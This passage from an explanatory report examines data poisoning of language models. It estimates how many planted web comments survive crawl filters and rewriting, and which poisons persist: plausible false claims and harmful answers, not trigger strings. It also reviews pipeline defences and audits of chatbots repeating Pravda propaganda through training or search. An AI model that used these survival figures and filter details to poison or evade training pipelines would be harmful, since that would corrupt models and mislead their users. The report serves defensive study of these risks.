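| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,200 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,400 |
| Page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the language filters | 40.4% | 520 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 240 |

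The filters remove some of these pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text, such as not being in English. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters evaluate whole documents, and a planted comment is usually a small part of one. In one test, a page passed with a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia.

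Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus built for Olmo 3. By this comparison, comments could affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contains.

The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a fraction of crawled pages and the second is a fraction of documents in the corpus, and most crawled pages never reach the corpus. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, planted text could appear in up to 3.4% × 71.9%, or 2.4%, of the final documents. Wikipedia would still supply far more words, because its articles are much longer than a comment.

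The 0.13% and 2.4% figures are both calculated as if someone added text to every page that has comments, but many of those pages would not accept it. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, only 23% had a comment form that worked without an account. Counting only such pages lowers the 0.13% to about 0.03%. The simulation also leaves out moderators, who might delete a planted comment before a crawler arrives, and protections against automated posting.

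HALFLIFE therefore estimates how much planted text could get through, not how much is in any corpus now. It covers one open pipeline, and other developers may use different crawlers, extraction programs and thresholds. Commercial developers do not publish their full pipelines, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for the most widely used chatbots. Planted text that reaches the corpus may not have a lasting effect, since instruction tuning removed most of the false preference in the same researchers' training experiments.

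### Why advertisements hardly matter

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements from automated networks, which also put one party's text on another party's page, do not reach the corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Of these slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder, and none held a text advertisement. The advertisements are missing because Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, without running the code that fetches them.

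Some crawlers do run that code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages again in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% held a separate frame, and extraction programs cannot read the content of such frames. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all either automatic topic suggestions or stray program code. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly, which may be part of the page's ordinary text.

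### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text. They took pages that had passed every filter, inserted four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
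| Word-for-word repetition of the prompt | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all the unnatural strings, including most of the triggers. It preserved about two thirds of the plausible claims, because a good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning whether or not it is true. If a developer rewrote every page after filtering, the figure for false claims in comments would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

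Paraphrasing each page several times might even make the surviving claims easier for a model to use, because the paraphrases would supply some of the varied wording that helped models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Nobody has tested this.

### Defences within the pipeline

Graf and colleagues proposed three further defences but did not test them. One is to remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. A short comment would then no longer get through just because the rest of the page is good. Extraction programs already differ in what they let through. But removing all comments would also discard useful text, such as readers' corrections.

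A second proposal is to check provenance, meaning where a text came from, and to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. A list of bad websites would not be enough, since a planted comment can appear on a reputable site. Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted web addresses "ad-hoc at best". They mention accepting content only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to alter more of them. This would not filter out popular misconceptions, which already appear on many sites.

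The third proposal is to compare copies of a page over time and treat newly added comments as a higher risk. Evidence from images suggests that change alone is a weak warning sign. In a dataset with images from 5.6 million web addresses, 4.2 million hosted at least one altered image within about nine months. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these addresses and found nothing malicious. If a system flagged every change, planted changes would be hard to find among the harmless ones, although flagging only new comments would reduce false alarms.

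Website owners can also reduce the exposure by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and moderating comments. These measures lower the first of the three probabilities, so they would protect every developer who crawls the site.

### What developers disclose about screening

Developers who publish their methods mostly describe screening for quality, not for false claims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes processing web data with heuristic filters, deduplication and quality classifiers, though pages about mathematics skip the classifiers. According to the report, "Every filtering decision trades corpus quality against token volume", which gives developers a reason not to filter too strictly. For scientific PDFs, *Olmo 3* adds a check for spam and for words typical of search-engine optimization.

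Bergmanis and colleagues give a rare account of screening for false information. They removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including ones that European authorities had restricted for spreading propaganda. Because they still found propaganda in the remaining Russian text, they sorted it into 200 topics and removed the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This eliminated about 5% of the Russian documents.

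The method does not separate false statements from true ones, so it would remove an accurate Russian article about the war in Ukraine along with the propaganda. The share of false text among the remaining documents about the war could therefore rise or fall. The study's five benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and general or school knowledge, so they don't show whether the screening made the model less likely to repeat propaganda.

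Publishing a pipeline's details lets outsiders test it, as Graf and colleagues did with Olmo 3, but it also gives attackers more information about the filters. Graf and colleagues write that it is still unknown how much this would help an attacker. In their trial, a language model used feedback from the filters to revise the planted comments over several rounds, but the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly.

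## Observations of public chatbots: what can be traced to training data

When a public chatbot makes a false claim, it may have learned the claim in training, found it by searching the web, or made it up. Only the first is evidence that false text has changed the model's weights. News reports often give just the question and the answer, and the answer can look the same in all three cases.

### How to tell learning from searching and guessing

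Asking the question again with web search switched off is the most direct test of whether a chatbot's false answer depends on search. If the false answer persists, the chatbot can produce it without searching. A missing link in the original answer is weaker evidence, because a chatbot can search the web without citing what it finds. The Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation online, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and found that the model searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

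A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so a chatbot can't have learned a claim from that data if the claim was first published later. An older claim is harder to trace, because even if it is in the training data, the chatbot may have found it through a search.

Researchers can also look for the text in an open collection such as Common Crawl. A match shows only that developers could have trained on the text. Text completion is a stronger test. Researchers give the opening of an article to a base model, which has only been pretrained, with no access to the web. If the model continues the article word for word at length, it has almost certainly trained on a copy.

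Comparing model versions helps date an error. If a newer model makes an error that an older one doesn't, the false text may have entered the training data in between. But versions also differ in size, search tools and later training, and any of these could change the answer.

Guessing is easiest to rule out when the claim is strange. Several chatbots might guess the same plausible wrong date, but they are unlikely to independently invent the same meaningless word.

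### A hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Germain described a clear case of retrieval in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, and ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the ranking.

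The chatbots must have found the article by searching, because developers can't collect a page, filter it, train a large model on it and release the model within a day. Schneier nevertheless introduces the story in *Poisoning AI Training Data* with the words "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". The experiment shows how easily a single page can reach a chatbot's answer through search, but it involved no training.

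Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this more systematically on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They chose subjects with little reliable coverage, which researchers call data voids, and published one page on each. Their page appeared in 31% of the responses, usually with a citation. The study excluded training-data poisoning, so the 31% measures only the effect of web search.

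### A nonsense term with a long history

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. It may have come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls that was printed in columns. According to Gizmodo, software seems to have read straight across the page and joined words from two unrelated lines. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) also points to a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

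The phrase then spread through the scientific literature. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* counted nearly two dozen articles on Google Scholar that contained it or a close variant. One article's senior author was an editor at the publisher Elsevier, which said it was "content" with the wording.

Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3 could not have retrieved the phrase from the web, because it completed text without searching, and it is very unlikely to have produced the phrase by chance. The researchers examined GPT-3's training data and concluded that the phrase had probably come from Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy”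 is real*. Claude 3.5, from a different developer, also produced the phrase.

This is the strongest case for tracing an error in widely used models to training data, but the comparison of versions is not conclusive. GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and BERT, so the rare phrase may have been in the training data of all three, with only GPT-3 large enough to memorize it. Outsiders also cannot check the full training data of the later commercial models.

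The phrase also shows why a rare error can persist. Accurate pages about microscopy are plentiful, but almost none contain the words "vegetative electron", so nearly all the text that does contain them has the error. If scientists use a chatbot to draft their papers and don't notice the phrase, they add new copies for later models to learn.

### An invented disease

The case of "bixonimania" is harder to classify. Researchers made up this condition and published information about it to see whether chatbots would accept it. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, in 2025 several popular chatbots might have told a user with sore, itchy eyes from too much screen time that bixonimania was the cause. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* presents the experiment as evidence that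 chatbots accept medical information even when it is obviously wrong.

If a user describes only symptoms and a chatbot replies with the name the researchers invented, it can't be guessing. It may be guessing when the user supplies the name, since a model can improvise a definition for any term that sounds medical. But the planted texts could have reached the chatbots through training or through a search, and a report of the answer alone doesn't show which. Testing the chatbots in 2025 with search switched off could have shown this.

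The experiment would be hard to repeat now. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania today will find articles about the hoax, and newer models may have been trained on them. We would therefore learn little about how the earlier chatbots went wrong if a current one answered correctly.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

The best-known claim about poisoned chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat. It published about 3.6 million articles that year, but few people seem to read them, so many researchers believe that its operators are writing for crawlers and search engines, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

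NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Moscow-based Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025 (UNITED24 Media). It asked about each claim in three styles, which gave 450 responses. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of responses. The chatbots debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

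Those citations suggest retrieval, and Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Euromaidan Press, however, reported that the network was infiltrating their training data. The audit doesn't support that stronger claim, because we can't tell from the percentage of false answers where those answers came from.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published a critical replication, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also argued that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had failed to separate answers that endorsed a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

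On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, producing 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, but only four of these used the link to support the claim. About a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it undeserved credit.

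The links were unevenly distributed across the questions.

| Type of question | Questions | Responses | Responses with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the result better than grooming does. When reliable outlets have written nothing about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, a search returns whatever else exists on the subject. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would also have appeared in answers about widely covered subjects.

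That last step is questionable, because a model that had learned false claims from its training data should also repeat them most on obscure subjects, where there are few accurate texts to outweigh them. The pattern therefore fits both explanations. The links and the dates are better evidence for retrieval. In November 2024, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Models released by early 2025 can't have learned much from that site through Common Crawl, though they may have learned the same claims elsewhere.

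The two explanations are compatible, because someone can fill a data void on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues did. Alyukov and colleagues consider this unlikely for Pravda, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject instead of concentrating on neglected ones. They call their study preliminary, and a different set of 13 questions could easily have changed the 5%.

In November 2025, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot again (UTS, 2025). Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The models, the search results and the available fact-checks could all have changed by then, so the retest doesn't show that NewsGuard's result was wrong.

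### Audits from 2026

Later audits found both much higher and much lower rates, largely because they asked different questions.

GDI deliberately chose data voids, asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly mentioned, such as the capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of those repetitions, or about 34% of all its answers, and Claude did so in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers. Asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. The Russian reports dated from July 2026 and the answers referred to August, so the models had almost certainly found the claim by searching.

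GDI also tried to remove the source by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites then appeared in the search results for one of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the claim didn't clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). This may be because sites missing from the list carried the same claims, but 34 pairs of answers are too few to draw a conclusion.

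The British think tank Demos studied claims spread by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions.

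The researchers found that the assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented subjects, so a shortage of reliable coverage doesn't explain the citations. The citations also became no more common as the election approached, which led the researchers to attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants select sources in each language. However, citing a source doesn't mean endorsing it, and the answers were generally factual.

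| Audit | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Claims spread by Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Claims linked to the Kremlin, some widely debunked | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
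| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | A national election | 4.0% to 34.6% cited a hostile-state source, depending on language |

These percentages don't form a trend, because an audit's rate depends on which questions it asks. The rate can be high if the audit asks only about subjects for which the only available page is false, and low if it includes widely debunked claims. None of the figures measures how often ordinary users receive false answers, which would require knowing what they ask.

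### Looking for propaganda in a model's weights

DFRLab prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, each time with the opening sentence of a known article. One article, published by the Russian state outlet RT in January 2023, repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

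This is good evidence that a piece of propaganda reached the weights of a large model. But continuing an article isn't the same as answering a question, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies showed, so a chatbot built on Llama might reject the laboratory story when a user asks about it.

The same method found nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have seen each article too rarely to memorise it. A failed completion doesn't show which explanation is correct or rule out a weaker effect on the model's answers.

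Chance and web design also affected what reached the training data. A network of Chinese public relations firms known as Glassbridge builds many of its pages with code that has to run in a browser. Common Crawl therefore saved these pages empty, as it does most advertising slots. Press releases on Glassbridge sites needed no such code, and the model could complete one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War.

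The test came too early to measure the effect of training on Pravda itself, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data. The number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, so later models could have trained on far more of them. DFRLab expects that this will "almost certainly" skew future answers, but nobody has yet measured such an effect.

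Some developers exclude the Pravda network from their training data, as Bergmanis and colleagues did for TildeOpen. DFRLab states that only complete retraining can repair a model that has already learned such material. This is probably too pessimistic, since Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor with as few as 100 examples that directly addressed it.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

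In 2026, some opponents of AI companies openly tried to feed false or useless text to crawlers. A project called Poison Fountain started in January to damage models through their training data. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to The Register, reports that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The free program iocaine generates nonsense for bots that copy websites without permission. Alden (2026) explains in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that the program is meant to make such copying uneconomic.

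No public evidence shows that either project has changed a model's weights. A crawler may download the text, but the usual filters remove much of what doesn't read like ordinary prose. If developers also rewrite the pages, hardly any random characters would survive, judging by Graf and colleagues' test. Iocaine could still achieve its purpose without affecting any model, because downloading and filtering useless pages costs money.

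### Why these cases give no poison count

Observations of public chatbots can show that a false claim reaches users. Combined with dates, searches of open corpora and text completion, they can sometimes show how the claim got into the chatbot's answers. People outside the company can't tell from this evidence how many false documents caused the effect, because they don't know how many copies passed the company's filters or how often the model trained on each one.

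The available counts come from earlier steps. Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but that count covers all its languages and doesn't show how many articles reached a corpus. The 40,000 English pages in Common Crawl are closer to the training data. A monthly crawl holds about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. A developer's filters could lower that rate to zero, or raise it by removing a larger share of the other pages. Calculating the conditional share would also require counting the accurate pages on each of Pravda's subjects.

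The archive counts don't predict what the model reproduced either. It reproduced an article that Common Crawl had archived 17 times but nothing from a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The number of copies of an article may matter more to memorisation than the size of a site, although two cases are too few to show this.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey figures on how many people use chatbots for news by the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches, among other factors, so an error in any of them affects the total. It also counts answers rather than training texts, and a hundred thousand people could receive the same false answer because a chatbot's search found one web page.

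Fully open models would permit a better test because their training data is available. Researchers could count the texts that make a claim and the texts that contradict it, then ask the model about the claim without web access. They would still need to train a second model without the false texts to prove that those texts caused the answer.
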